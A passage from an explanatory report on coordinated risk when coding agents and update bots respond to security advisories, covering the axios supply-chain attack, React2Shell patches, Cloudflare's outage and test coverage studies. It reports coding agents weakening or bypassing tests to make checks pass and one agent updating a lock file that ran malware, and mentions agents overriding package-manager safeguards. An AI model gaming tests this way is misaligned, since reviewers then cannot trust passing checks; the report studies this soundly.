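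Turning off auto-merge would not solve this problem by itself. If 241 careful people had each reviewed one pull request that morning, each would have seen a reasonable change with passing checks, and most would have approved it. Agent pull requests usually do have only one reviewer. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests on GitHub from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed and edited the agent's code. Including cases in which one person reviewed the code without editing it, the share was close to nine in ten. Even in small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests over those three months, most had only one reviewer.

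The study covered public repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, so companies' private repositories may differ. It also can't show whether more reviewers would have caught more problems. A second reviewer of the same upgrade would have learned nothing about the gateway. Someone can approve the combination only if they see both changes as one response, which a later section discusses.

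### Is this only ordinary automation risk?

Another objection is that none of this is new. Engineers have long known that working parts can fail in combination, and simple automation can cause an outage without a language model. In June 2026, GitHub's code-review jobs failed because the service automatically updated a dependency to an incompatible new release, according to the *Postmortem Library*, a collection of incident reports from the software vendor ilert. GitHub's response included locking the dependency to a version known to work and adding compatibility checks.

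The objection is largely right about the first pattern, in which the same change happens everywhere. Even without language-model agents, update bots with broad auto-merge rules could install a faulty parselib in thousands of repositories. Agents make a bigger difference to the other two patterns because they can choose among more actions, edit code and adapt to failing tests.

In the login example, Dependabot alone would have opened 240 pull requests at about 10:02, and all of them would have failed their tests because the sample tokens lacked a field. Auto-merge would have left them open. A developer would eventually have read about the new field and might have asked whether the gateway forwarded it. Dependabot also couldn't have written the filter, so the changes that clashed existed only because agents could edit code. Developers could have made both changes by hand, but they would have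 taken longer than ten minutes and had more chances to hear about each other's work.

Companies are using agents for these cases. GitLab (2026) sells a service that starts with a rule-based upgrade to the nearest fixed version. If the upgrade breaks the build, an agent studies the errors, the package's changelog and the customer's code, then edits the code until the checks pass. If it can't get them to pass, it stops and reports what it found. The service never merges its own changes, so a person still makes the final decision, but they see passing checks where a bot would have left failing ones. Spotify built its agent, Honk, for a similar reason. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* explains that fixed scripts ran into every unusual case when applied to thousands of components, so the company began to use a model for the edits.

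Failing tests often need this kind of adaptation. Luo and colleagues collected 203 real dependency upgrades that had required projects to change their code. In 142 of them, the projects' developers had also revised existing tests or test data to match the new version. The service agents' edits to the sample tokens at 10:08 were therefore normal maintenance.

The best of ten combinations of model and agent software completed 100 of the 203 upgrades. Some agents made the new version behave like the old one. In an upgrade of ArcadeDB, a database program, adding one to the largest permitted integer should have produced an error under the new version. Two agent products running the same model each wrote code that preserved the old result. A bot that only changes version numbers can't make this mistake. In a company with many services, the mistake could leave one service with the old behaviour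 after the others had moved to the new one.

Agents also sometimes weakened or bypassed a test to get a passing result. Luo and colleagues found this in 71 of 1,262 failed attempts, or about 6%. The figure is approximate because other language models assigned the labels, and the first two agreed only moderately. A reviewer who looks only at whether the checks passed can't tell whether an agent weakened a test or correctly updated it.

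The same abilities could help prevent a clash. Unlike Dependabot, an agent can read the gateway's code before upgrading a login library, or search other repositories for open changes that depend on a field it plans to remove. But it can't do either if the company restricts each agent to its own repository, which is a sensible precaution against misuse.

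## What happened when automated updates spread a malicious release of axios?

Axios is a JavaScript package that programs use to send requests over the web, and developers download it more than 100 million times a week. On 31 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it. Within about five minutes, Dependabot had put the first one into a public repository. Within an hour, a script had merged it into the main branch of another repository without anyone reading it. The malicious version spread much as a faulty parselib fix would, but a new release triggered the spread rather than an advisory, and the bots that investigators named were rule-based rather than coding agents.

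### How the attacker published the release

The attacker began by deceiving axios's lead maintainer. *Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, includes a copy of the maintainer's account. About two weeks before the release, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a notice that something on their computer was out of date. The supposed update was a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine, and the attacker used it to get the credentials for publishing axios on npm. Microsoft (2026) attributes the attack to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly aims to steal cryptocurrency.

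Version 1.14.1 appeared on npm at 00:21 UTC, and version 0.30.4, for users of an older branch, at 01:00. In 1.14.1, the attacker left the program code from 1.14.0 unchanged and only added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, which axios never uses. npm runs install scripts by default, and the one in plain-crypto-js downloaded a trojan. Kurmi (2026) reports in *axios Compromised on npm* that the script contacted the attacker's server within two seconds of the install command.

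A repository's tests would normally still pass, because axios itself worked as before. Running the tests could also trigger the malicious code, since a test run normally starts by installing the dependencies.

### Three hours on the registry

The published timelines agree closely on when the attack began. Datadog's *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) gives the registry's timestamp for version 1.14.1 as 00:21:58. The timelines differ more on when the attack ended. The maintainer's post-mortem puts the removal of both versions at 03:15, and Kurmi infers the same time from the last change to axios's registry entry, because npm doesn't publish removal times. Datadog puts the removal at about 03:40. By either account, the malicious release was dangerous for about three hours, because npm had begun replacing plain-crypto-js with a harmless placeholder by 03:25.

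Automated scanners had detected it much sooner. A scanner from the security company Socket flagged plain-crypto-js at 00:05, sixteen minutes before the axios release that depended on it, according to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*. Sharma (2026) writes in *Behind the Scenes* that a scanner from StepSecurity, the security vendor where he and Kurmi work, rejected the axios release as soon as it was published. Both accounts come from companies that sell security products. Even if they are accurate, Dependabot can still propose a release elsewhere after one company's scanner flags it.

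It took longer to warn people, partly because the attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account. Kurmi posted a warning on axios's GitHub page, the attacker deleted it, and Kurmi posted it again. By Sharma's count, this happened about twenty times. A second maintainer had fewer permissions than the hijacked account, so he could not lock the attacker out and had to contact npm directly.

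According to Tenable's timeline, Elastic Security Labs filed an advisory with the axios project at 01:50. The malicious release had already been spreading for almost an hour and a half, so the early updates were version updates and can't have been responses to the advisory. Singapore's cyber security agency (CSA) published its *Advisory on Axios Supply Chain Attack via Compromised npm Account* (2026) on 1 April, after npm had removed both versions.

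### How many repositories took the update?

The main measurements come from GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning*. GitGuardian sells tools that find leaked credentials, and the article recommends using such tools. The first change it found in a public repository was a Dependabot commit made five minutes after the release. GitHub's records support this timing, since they show an automated job in another repository installing the malicious version at about 00:27.

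GitGuardian counted at least 895 public repositories that upgraded to a malicious version, 527 of which it could still examine at the time of its analysis. The change came through a direct push to a branch in 313 of those and through a pull request in the other 214. Bots opened 154 of the pull requests: 111 by Dependabot, 30 by Renovate, and the other 13 by bots GitGuardian does not name.

The article says that 95 of "those pull requests", or 60%, reached the main branch, and that a bot merged 50 of them. GitGuardian probably means the 154 pull requests that bots opened, since 95 is about 62% of those but only 44% of all 214. Either way, non-bot accounts merged the other 45. If people were behind those accounts, having a person make the final decision did not keep the malicious version out.

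The 50 merges by bots are the clearest evidence that updates went through without a person. They account for a little under a tenth of the 527 repositories that GitGuardian could examine. GitGuardian concludes more broadly that changes went into main branches "without a single human approval", but it doesn't identify who made the 313 direct pushes. Some may have come from developers who updated their packages by hand that night, and others from coding agents, although GitGuardian doesn't report any from agents.

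Another published number is probably wrong. Tenable writes that StepSecurity's monitoring tool detected contact with the attacker's server in more than 12,000 projects, but Kurmi gives 12,000 as the number of public repositories that use the tool, and says only that it detected the malicious package in "multiple" projects. One was Backstage, a popular framework for building internal developer websites, whose team said the affected job was isolated and the project was safe.

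Even 895 is small compared with the more than 17 million repositories that, according to Sharma, depend on axios. GitGuardian's count leaves out private repositories and builds that installed the package without changing a file in the repository. Timing probably explains much of the rest of the gap. Update bots usually check for new releases on a schedule. A bot that checks once a day at a random hour has a one-in-eight chance of checking within a given three-hour period, and one that checks weekly has a one-in-56 chance.

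An advisory would probably reach a larger share of the affected repositories than the malicious release did. Security updates don't wait for a schedule, and the fixed version normally stays on the registry, so a repository that misses the first three hours can still be updated the next day. The axios figures therefore show how fast the bots can act, but they don't reliably indicate how many would respond to an advisory.

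### What happened at JHipster

GitGuardian describes one automatic merge in detail. JHipster is an open-source tool that generates web applications, and its main repository is called generator-jhipster. Dubois (2026), in *Fwd*, a message to the project's mailing list, passes on a notice from GitHub that lists the jobs in which the malicious code ran. Together with the axios timeline, the two accounts give this sequence, with the times of the proposal and merge worked out from GitGuardian's 40 and 56 minutes:

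| Time (UTC) | In generator-jhipster | At axios and npm |
|---|---|---|
| 00:21 | | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1 |
| 00:27 | An automated job installs the malicious version | |
| About 01:01 | Dependabot proposes the update | |
| About 01:17 | Auto-merge merges it | |
| 01:38 | | The second maintainer proposes marking the bad versions as deprecated |
| 01:50 | | Elastic files an advisory |
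| 03:13 | The period covered by GitHub's notice ends | |
| 03:15 | | npm removes the malicious versions |

A short script in the repository turned on auto-merge for any pull request from Dependabot's account, unless it was a major version change. The update to 1.14.1 qualified because it replaced another 1.x version. The automated checks probably took up the 16 minutes between proposal and merge.

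The script did not check who had published the release. Axios normally published its 1.x versions through an automated process on GitHub, which left a record of their origin in the npm registry. Datadog found that 1.14.1 had no such record and that the maintainer's email address had changed. A program could have checked for both warning signs, but neither affects the size of a version change.

JHipster's rule was not unusual. GitGuardian says a simple search of GitHub's public code finds thousands of scripts that merge Dependabot's updates automatically. Nais's template script has nearly the same condition as JHipster's rule, and neither distinguishes security updates from version updates.

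The malware first ran at JHipster before auto-merge was involved. GitHub's notice lists nine affected jobs in generator-jhipster, and the earliest ran more than half an hour before Dependabot proposed anything. The notice does not explain why that job installed the new version. The job probably chose axios from a range of acceptable versions, without a lock file to hold it to an older one. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026), a later edition of Datadog's article, shows that a range such as "1.13.6 or any later 1.x version" would have selected 1.14.1 during the attack. Turning off auto-merge would therefore have kept the malicious version out of the main branch, but it would not have prevented the first infection. The three-day cooldown that GitHub later made the default for Dependabot would not have prevented it either, because the cooldown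 applies to the bot's proposals and not to what npm installs.

GitHub also found affected jobs in four related repositories and confirmed that the malicious code had exchanged data with the attacker's server. It advised the team to treat every credential available to those jobs as stolen. The actual loss may have been smaller, because Datadog found that the Linux version of the trojan crashed in automated build jobs after sending the attacker a list of files. However, GitHub didn't specify in its notice which operating system JHipster's jobs used.

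The merge put the malicious package into JHipster's main branch. GitGuardian describes this as production code, but there is no sign that JHipster shipped the package to users. Dubois replaced the project's credential for Docker Hub, a service that distributes packaged programs, and found no activity in its logs since the last release. The clean-up was much slower than the merge. Dubois forwarded GitHub's notice on 3 April, three days after the attack, and a day later the team was still trying to find out who owned one of its npm credentials.

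### When the test itself runs the malicious update

Earlier in March, a different attacker had compromised trivy-action, a component that runs the Trivy security scanner inside automated jobs on GitHub. GitGuardian blames credentials that Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, had failed to replace after an earlier breach. Datadog considers the axios and Trivy attacks unrelated. The malicious component in the trivy-action attack was part of the job itself, unlike at JHipster, where a job happened to install a malicious package.

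A job can refer to such a component by a version label or by a commit hash, which identifies one exact state of its files. An attacker who controls the component can attach an existing label to different code but cannot change which code an old hash identifies. Security guides therefore recommend pinning the component, which means referring to it by its hash.

GitGuardian found a few cases in which Renovate undid this protection. The version label now pointed to the attacker's code, and Renovate replaced the old hash with the new one while the version number stayed the same. Proposing this change to the file that defines the job started the job, which ran the attacker's code.

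The damage then depended on how the owner had set up the job. GitGuardian explains that with GitHub's ordinary trigger for pull requests, the code got no stored secrets and could only read the repository, which was still enough to expose a private project's source code. Another trigger, `pull_request_target`, gave it every secret stored for the job. In either case, the code ran before a reviewer could reject the change. GitGuardian doesn't say how many repositories this affected.

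### A coding agent updates a lock file

Investigators report a coding agent in only one of these incidents, which began with LiteLLM, a Python library that connects programs to language models. Attackers compromised LiteLLM in the same campaign as Trivy. GitGuardian helped one company investigate an infection in a small machine-learning experiment that used the library. A coding agent working on the experiment had decided to update the experiment's lock file, and the update downloaded and ran the malware. The company's security monitoring didn't cover the experiment, and people discovered the infection only because the computer was under an unusually heavy load.

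This case resembles the behaviour of coding agents much more closely than the axios updates do, but it involved only one agent and one project. GitGuardian does not name the company or the agent, or explain why the agent chose to update the file. It also doesn't mention an advisory or give any sign that other agents made the same choice at the same time.

An agent can also be harder to restrict than an update bot. A company can set Dependabot's rules in a configuration file, but a coding agent may choose a different installation tool for each task. GitGuardian gives the example of a company that has put safeguards on uv, a Python package manager, but whose agent installs the package with pip, an older package manager without those safeguards. GitGuardian recommends setting the same minimum release age in every package manager on the machine, including those that nobody uses. An agent could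 still override the settings, but it would be less likely to bypass them by accident.

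## What happened when the React2Shell advisory set off fixes across many organisations?

The axios attack spread through a new release before the advisory came out, but with React2Shell the advisory came first. On 3 December 2025, the developers of React, a JavaScript library for building web pages, announced a flaw that let anyone run code on a vulnerable server without logging in. Within a week, companies had responded with patches, firewall rules and automated pull requests. One of them, Cloudflare, brought down part of its own network while trying to protect its customers.

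### From private report to public exploits

React2Shell was a flaw in React Server Components, a feature that runs part of a web program on the server. React converts a visitor's request into a function call there, and a specially written request could make the server run the attacker's code instead. The flaw has a severity score of 10 out of 10. Next.js, a popular framework built on React, inherited the flaw. Its main developer, Vercel, also hosts websites.

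According to the timeline in React (2025), the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw to Meta on 29 November. Meta confirmed it the next day, and developers had a fix by 1 December. The React team then spent two days checking the fix privately with hosting companies and other open-source projects before publishing it. Vercel's *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) says the company and the React team wrote firewall rules, which were running for all Vercel customers before the announcement. A few organisations could therefore prepare together, while everyone else learned of the flaw and the fix at the same time.

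Everyone else had little time to patch. A working public exploit began to circulate about 30 hours after the disclosure, according to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025). Vercel later urged the owners of any site that was online and unpatched at 1 p.m. Pacific time on 4 December to replace the site's passwords and keys. GitHub now applies a three-day cooldown to routine updates. The same wait for this patch would have left a server exposed for almost two days after the exploit appeared.

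### Six patches in five months

The first patch stopped attackers from running code on the server, and Story and Markbåge (2025) confirmed in *Next.js Security Update* on 11 December that it was still fully effective. But researchers trying to bypass it had found two more flaws in the same packages, which React (2025) announced that day. One let an attacker trap a server in an endless loop so that it stopped responding (denial of service). The other could reveal the source code of functions on the server, including any passwords written into it. The fix for the endless loop missed a case, which the React team found and corrected the same day.

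More flaws followed in 2026. In January, React (2025) was updated to list another group of denial-of-service flaws. Netlify's *Security Update* (2026) reported one more on 8 April, and Docker's *CVE-2026-23869* lists the versions that fixed it. On 6 May, the React and Next.js teams patched twelve flaws, including one in React Server Components, according to Netlify. Vercel lists the React versions from that release.

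| Date | What the release fixed | Fixed React versions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Remote code execution | 19.0.1, 19.1.2, 19.2.1 |
| 11 December 2025 | Source-code exposure and part of a denial-of-service flaw | 19.0.2, 19.1.3, 19.2.2 |
| 11 December 2025 | The case that the previous fix had missed | 19.0.3, 19.1.4, 19.2.3 |
| 26 January 2026 | Further denial-of-service flaws | 19.0.4, 19.1.5, 19.2.4 |
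| By 8 April 2026 | Another denial-of-service flaw | 19.0.5, 19.1.6, 19.2.5 |
| 6 May 2026 | Another denial-of-service flaw | 19.0.6, 19.1.7, 19.2.6 |

A repository on the 19.2 line that took every fix as it came out would have upgraded six times in about five months, including twice on 11 December. Each time, the next advisory applied to the version it had just installed. A team that waited until 12 December could have upgraded once, straight to 19.2.3, instead of three times, but its server would have been open to remote code execution for about a week after the exploit appeared. Updating at once was the better choice, even though it meant repeating the work.

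The React team says that after a critical disclosure, researchers commonly look for related weaknesses in the neighbouring code, as they did in 2021 after Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library. An organisation that lets agents respond to advisories should therefore expect several rounds of changes to the same packages, some only hours apart.

Next.js users went through the same sequence with different version numbers. *Security Advisory* (Story and Markbåge, 2025) listed the first safe versions on 3 December, and an update eight days later replaced all of them.

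| Next.js release line | Safe version on 3 December | Safe version on 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| 15.0 | 15.0.5 | 15.0.7 |
| 15.1 | 15.1.9 | 15.1.11 |
| 15.2 | 15.2.6 | 15.2.8 |
| 15.3 | 15.3.6 | 15.3.8 |
| 15.4 | 15.4.8 | 15.4.10 |
| 15.5 | 15.5.7 | 15.5.9 |
| 16.0 | 16.0.7 | 16.0.10 |

The set of affected repositories changed too. Stable releases of Next.js 14 did not have the original flaw, and Story and Markbåge told people on some experimental releases of version 14 to go back to a stable one. On 11 December, stable Next.js 14 turned out to have the denial-of-service flaw, which version 14.2.35 fixed. Teams on stable version 14 then had to upgrade, whether they had correctly downgraded to it or had correctly done nothing until then.

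Instructions can also go out of date for some versions before others. Vercel's bulletin, last updated on 26 December, recommends 16.0.10 for the 16.0 line and 15.5.7 for the 15.5 line, but only 16.0.10 includes the fixes of 11 December. Both versions stop remote code execution, which is the bulletin's subject, and a notice at the top directs readers to a separate bulletin about the later flaws. But a script or an agent that took its version numbers from the table alone would have protected sites on the 16.0 line against all the December flaws and left those on the 15.5 line open to two of them.

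Next.js has since changed how it releases security fixes. In July 2026, it began announcing most of them in advance, keeping unscheduled patches for emergencies such as React2Shell (Next.js, 2026). *July 2026 Security Release* (Imm, Story and Silbermann, 2026) describes the nine flaws covered by the first scheduled release. In August, the team learned of a second critical flaw shortly before a planned release, so it moved the release forward by a day and fixed both flaws together "so users only need to upgrade once" (Next.js, 2026). Combining fixes reduces the number of rounds of upgrades. Announcing the date may lead more teams to upgrade at the same time, since they can all prepare for the same day, but more people will also be at work to watch the result.

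### What Vercel's automated pull requests contained

On the evening of 8 December, California time, Vercel also announced that Vercel Agent, its automated code reviewer, could find vulnerable projects and open pull requests to upgrade them. By then the patch had been out for five days and exploits for about four, so these pull requests were for projects that had not upgraded in the first few days.

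One public example is Vercel's *Fix React Server Components CVE vulnerabilities*. According to its description, a tool called fix-react2shell-next scanned every manifest in the project, then moved Next.js and three packages that contain React's server code to secure versions. Story and Markbåge describe the tool's changes as "deterministic version bumps", which means that the same project and the same list of safe versions always produce the same result.

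So although the product is called an agent, a rule-based program made the change in this example, much as Dependabot would have. Vercel does not say which steps, if any, used a language model. The task hardly needed one, because the fixes were patch releases that users could normally install without changing their own code.

Before proposing an upgrade, Vercel ran the updated project in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a failure can't affect the live site. Each pull request also linked to a preview of the updated site so the owner could try it by hand (Vercel's *Automated React2Shell vulnerability patching is now available*). Vercel called the results "verified fixes" in the announcement, but the example pull request included the warning "We can't guarantee it's comprehensive, and it may contain mistakes" and a request to read Vercel's guidance before merging.

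The timing alone justified the caution. A sandbox run can show that a site still works after an upgrade, but not that the new version will still be considered safe three days later. A pull request opened on 8 December and merged on the 12th would have installed a version with two known flaws, unless Vercel had updated the pull request in between.

Customers normally made the final decision on whether to merge. Vercel told customers in its bulletin to start the upgrades from their dashboard, but described the pull requests as automatic in its announcement, so it isn't clear whether a person had to request each one. The example pull request was a draft and was still unmerged in May 2026. For projects connected to Vercel through their repositories, merging also puts the new version into production, so a single approval was enough to merge and deploy it.

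Vercel did act without waiting for customers in two other ways. It blocked new deployments of vulnerable versions, so a team with an unrelated change to publish had to upgrade first. It also began patching existing projects over several days in v0, its chat-based tool for building web apps.

Neither the bulletin nor the announcement gives the number of pull requests that Vercel Agent opened or that customers merged. Vercel did release figures for its firewall. The security news site CyberScoop reports that the company paid $1 million for 20 ways of getting past the firewall, and that this work helped it block more than six million exploit attempts. Without similar figures for the pull requests, nobody outside Vercel can tell whether they patched a large share of the vulnerable projects or how many sites, if any, they broke.

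### How Cloudflare's protective change caused an outage

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Its web application firewall inspects incoming requests and blocks those that look like attacks. To inspect a request, Cloudflare's servers hold its contents in a buffer, a reserved area of memory. The buffer held 128 kilobytes, but Next.js applications accept requests of up to one megabyte by default. Cloudflare therefore decided to raise the buffer's limit to one megabyte to protect as many React users as possible.

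Engineers sent out the larger buffer through a gradual deployment system. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the new size. They didn't need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off through the global configuration system, which has no gradual mode and sends changes to every server within seconds.

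Cloudflare (2025) explains why such a minor step caused an outage. The firewall's rules come in sets, and a rule with the action "execute" runs another set, in this case the test rules. To switch the tool off, the engineers used a killswitch that tells the servers to skip a rule. The older version of Cloudflare's server software correctly skipped the "execute" rule but then looked for its results. It found none and returned an error page instead of the website. The mistake had been in the code for years but had caused no trouble because nobody had ever used the killswitch on an "execute" rule.

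The configuration change went out at 08:47 UTC on 5 December and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back to normal a minute later. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for roughly 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

The outage hit websites that ran on the older software and used Cloudflare's managed set of firewall rules, whether or not they used React. An online shop that had never used React could have gone offline because Cloudflare was responding to a React advisory, and no test in the shop's own repository could have prevented it.

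Cloudflare's engineers made both decisions, and its account does not mention coding agents. Still, the outage is a real case of permitted steps that combined badly. The engineers followed the standard procedure for the killswitch, which had worked before. Gradual deployment exposed the problem with the testing tool early, but they used it only for the change that looked risky. They deployed the other change, which looked harmless, everywhere at once, and it failed.

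### What Cloudflare changed afterwards

Cloudflare already knew that its configuration system was dangerous, because a faulty update to its bot-detection system had spread across the network on 18 November and caused an outage of more than two hours. The company had planned changes to prevent a repeat but had not finished them by 5 December, when it believes they would have helped.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published two weeks after the second outage, sets out a plan to put configuration changes through the same staged release process as new software. Configuration changes had previously skipped these stages. New software went first to Cloudflare's own employees and then to a growing share of customers, starting with those on free accounts. If a measurement such as the error rate looked wrong at any stage, the system could restore the old version without human help.

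Cloudflare set itself a deadline of the end of March 2026 and announced on 1 May that the work was complete (*Code Orange*, 2026). A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them in stages, monitors the results and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Cloudflare writes that its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases".

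Other measures reduce the damage when a bad change gets through. If a server receives a configuration it can't read, it now keeps using the last one that worked, where possible. If that isn't possible, each product has a rule for whether to let traffic through with reduced protection or stop it. Cloudflare also keeps separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, so a faulty update to one copy doesn't reach the rest.

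Staff had also lost time during both outages because Cloudflare's own security systems kept them from the tools they needed. The company added backup ways into 18 important services and practised using these backups with more than 200 employees in April. It also wrote down its engineering rules and uses AI reviewers to check code against them. When a reviewer flags a possible violation, the change needs an extra review by a person.

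Cloudflare believes that this work would have prevented both outages, but it hasn't published a test that repeats the December change under the new system. The claim is plausible because the December error appeared as soon as the change reached a server with the older software. A first stage that included a few such servers would probably have revealed it.

### How much of this work do coding agents do?

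When React2Shell was disclosed, update bots and people still did nearly all the work of responding to advisories in public repositories. In *Who Said CVE?*, Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026) searched 2,793 GitHub repositories for pull requests that named a vulnerability by its official identifier, such as CVE-2025-55182. The search covered January to July 2025. Bots named a vulnerability this way in 4,184 pull requests, people in 1,247 and coding agents in 34.

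Agents therefore accounted for about 0.6% of the pull requests. The figure is approximate because a pull request can count in more than one group, for example when a bot comments on a person's work. It also leaves out any fix that didn't name an identifier. Rooijendijk and colleagues chose repositories in which coding agents had already opened pull requests, so the agents' share across all of GitHub was probably smaller.

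In a second study, *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started with 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, from the same collection of public repositories. They selected candidates by keyword, read them, and confirmed that 1,293 (just under 4%) were mainly about security. They classified 113 of these as dependency updates, the kind of change usually needed after an advisory about a package. Most of the others added security features or fixed flaws, often in the project's own code.

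If all 113 updates were responses to advisories, and the counts for bots and people stay the same, the agents' share rises to about 2%. The two studies used different definitions, so 0.6% to 2% is only a rough range for the first seven months of 2025. The range is also out of date, because React2Shell came four months later and GitHub didn't let users assign Dependabot alerts to coding agents until April 2026. The share has probably grown since then, but we can't tell from either study by how much.

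Siddiq and colleagues also found that the agents' security-related pull requests took a median of 3.9 hours to close, compared with about seven minutes for the rest. Dependency updates took a median of 4.4 hours. Security-related pull requests were also merged less often (61.5% against 77.3%). The researchers interpret the longer times as a sign of closer scrutiny, although a pull request may also wait because nobody has looked at it.

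Results differed widely between agents. The median security pull request from Cognition's Devin took almost 24 hours to close, compared with about four minutes for OpenAI's Codex. Of Codex's closed security pull requests, 87% were merged. The study doesn't show whether Codex was better, had easier tasks or worked for less cautious owners.

### Does any incident match the whole scenario?

Neither of the React2Shell cases is an example of several coding agents causing harm together by responding to the same advisory, and neither is the axios attack or the LiteLLM infection.

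| Incident | What started it | Who or what made the changes | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel's pull requests | An advisory | An automated tool, in an unpublished number of projects | None reported |
| Cloudflare's outage | An advisory | Engineers | Errors on about 28% of its traffic for 25 minutes |
| Axios | A malicious release | Mainly update bots, where investigators could tell | Malware in build jobs and main branches |
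| LiteLLM | A malicious release | One coding agent | An infected experiment |

Vercel's pull requests are the closest example of the response, since one company proposed the same upgrade to many customers after one advisory. Cloudflare's case is the closest example of the harm. No documented case connects the two by showing the agents' own changes clashing or failing together.

A real case could be hard to recognise. Coding agents sometimes work through a developer's own account, so the repository's history may show only that person's name. Each company also investigates its own outages. If forty companies had each lost a service for ten minutes on 4 December because their agents made the same mistake, each might have written its own report about a bad upgrade and would have had no reason to look for the others.

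## What do passing checks miss when several changes are open at once?

Auto-merge rules use passing checks as evidence that a change is safe. That evidence is incomplete even for a single dependency update, because tests exercise only part of the outside code that a program uses. When several changes are open at once, each set of checks also tests the program without the other changes, so the tested version is no longer the one in use after they merge.

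### How often do tests catch a faulty update?

Most dependency updates pass their tests. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Monce, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Jayasuriya and colleagues upgraded the dependencies of 8,086 Java packages to the newest versions. Tests failed in only 2.3% of cases. The pass rate doesn't show whether nearly all the upgrades were harmless or the tests missed many harmful ones.

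In *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2021) planted faults in the libraries used by 262 Java projects. They made 1,122,420 artificial updates, each with a small error such as a plus sign in place of a minus. The projects' own tests caught an average of 47% of the faults in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect ones, the packages that other packages bring in.

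Even these figures make the tests look better than they are, because the researchers planted faults only in functions that the tests already ran. Tests can't catch faults in code they don't run, and in a larger group of 521 projects, they typically reached 58% of calls to direct dependencies and about 20% of calls to indirect ones.

Hejderup and Gousios also examined 22 real pull requests from Dependabot in April 2020 and judged four of the updates unsafe. Three of those four passed the projects' tests. Their tool Uppdatera, which traces which changed library functions a program can reach, flagged all four but also raised false alarms about seven safe updates. Four unsafe updates are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits the larger experiment.

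Monce and colleagues write that tests miss such changes either because no test runs the affected code or because a test runs it but doesn't check the result closely enough. In one of their examples, a function in the Java library Commons Text used to return an ordinary list of words, but in version 1.10 it returned a list of fixed length. A test that splits "apple,banana" and checks for two fruits passes with either version, but code elsewhere in the program that adds a third fruit to the list crashes with version 1.10.

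Tests do better against obvious faults. In a small trial, Monce and colleagues replaced the entire contents of library functions with a default return value such as zero, and existing tests caught 89% of the 158 faults. Real updates seldom contain faults this obvious. According to *Who Broke Me?* (2026), Kong and colleagues found that 68.1% of the breaking changes marked by npm maintainers were changes in behaviour, the largest category.

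A coding agent could write the missing tests before it upgrades a package. Raj, Baudry and Costa (2026) tried this in *BreakGuard* with three language models on 89 real Java updates that had broken the projects using them. Tests from the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, detected 27 of the 89 breaks, or about 30%. Most of the misses came from tests that didn't compile. GPT-4o produced at least one working test for only 31 of the updates, and it caught the break in 27 of those. It had one attempt at each test. An agent that can read the compiler's errors and try again should do better, as should a newer model.

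A second weakness, that the generated tests rarely check output values, may be harder to remove. Across all three models, 3,566 test cases revealed a break, 3,390 of them by crashing on a missing class or method. Only 25 checked an output value. The review *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) finds more broadly that, without an explicit specification, generated tests detect crashes but miss wrong results that cause no error. Developer-written tests had also caught all 89 breaks, so Raj and colleagues' figure doesn't show how many additional breaks an agent's tests would find.

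### Do agents choose safe versions?

Tests also can't distinguish a vulnerable package from a patched one if both behave the same in ordinary use. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked the versions that agents and people chose against the vulnerabilities already public on the day of each pull request. The study covered 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories.

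| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Share with a known vulnerability | 2.46% | 1.64% |
| Vulnerable choices for which a patched version existed | 86.6% | 83.3% |
| Vulnerable choices that needed a new major version to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Dependency changes that introduced a vulnerability | 924 | 659 |
| Dependency changes that fixed one | 826 | 1,975 |

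Agents introduced 98 more vulnerabilities than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. The agents' mistakes were also harder to undo. Undoing more than a third of them required a new major version, which may force the project to rewrite its own code.

Singla and colleagues didn't match the tasks, so their comparison doesn't show that people choose better than agents when they do the same job. People's pull requests contained nearly ten dependency changes each, compared with fewer than two in the agents'. Some of the people were probably doing bulk upgrades, which can remove many vulnerabilities at once. The agents' pull requests also date from before August 2025, and GitHub's Copilot agent didn't start checking new dependencies against the Advisory Database until that October.

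A required scan could catch most of these choices, since the vulnerabilities were already public. It would help less with the gaps in the tests, because a scanner can confirm that the shop now uses parselib 2.4.3 but can't confirm that 2.4.3 still reads prices correctly.

### How do two sound changes break each other?

Git, the program that stores a repository's history, merges two branches by comparing each with their last common version. If only one branch has changed a passage, Git keeps that change. If both have changed it in different ways, Git reports a textual conflict and stops.

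Suppose the parselib advisory concerns how the package reads decimals. One agent avoids the flaw by storing the shop's prices as whole pence and updates every existing use of the price function to match. Meanwhile, another agent adds free delivery for orders of £50 or more.

```python
# prices.py on the main branch: "20.00" gives 20.0 pounds
def read_price(text):
    return parselib.decimal(text)

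# prices.py after the first agent's change: "20.00" gives 2000 pence
def read_price(text):
    return int(text.replace(".", ""))

# delivery.py, a new file from the second agent
def free_delivery(text):
    return read_price(text) >= 50
```

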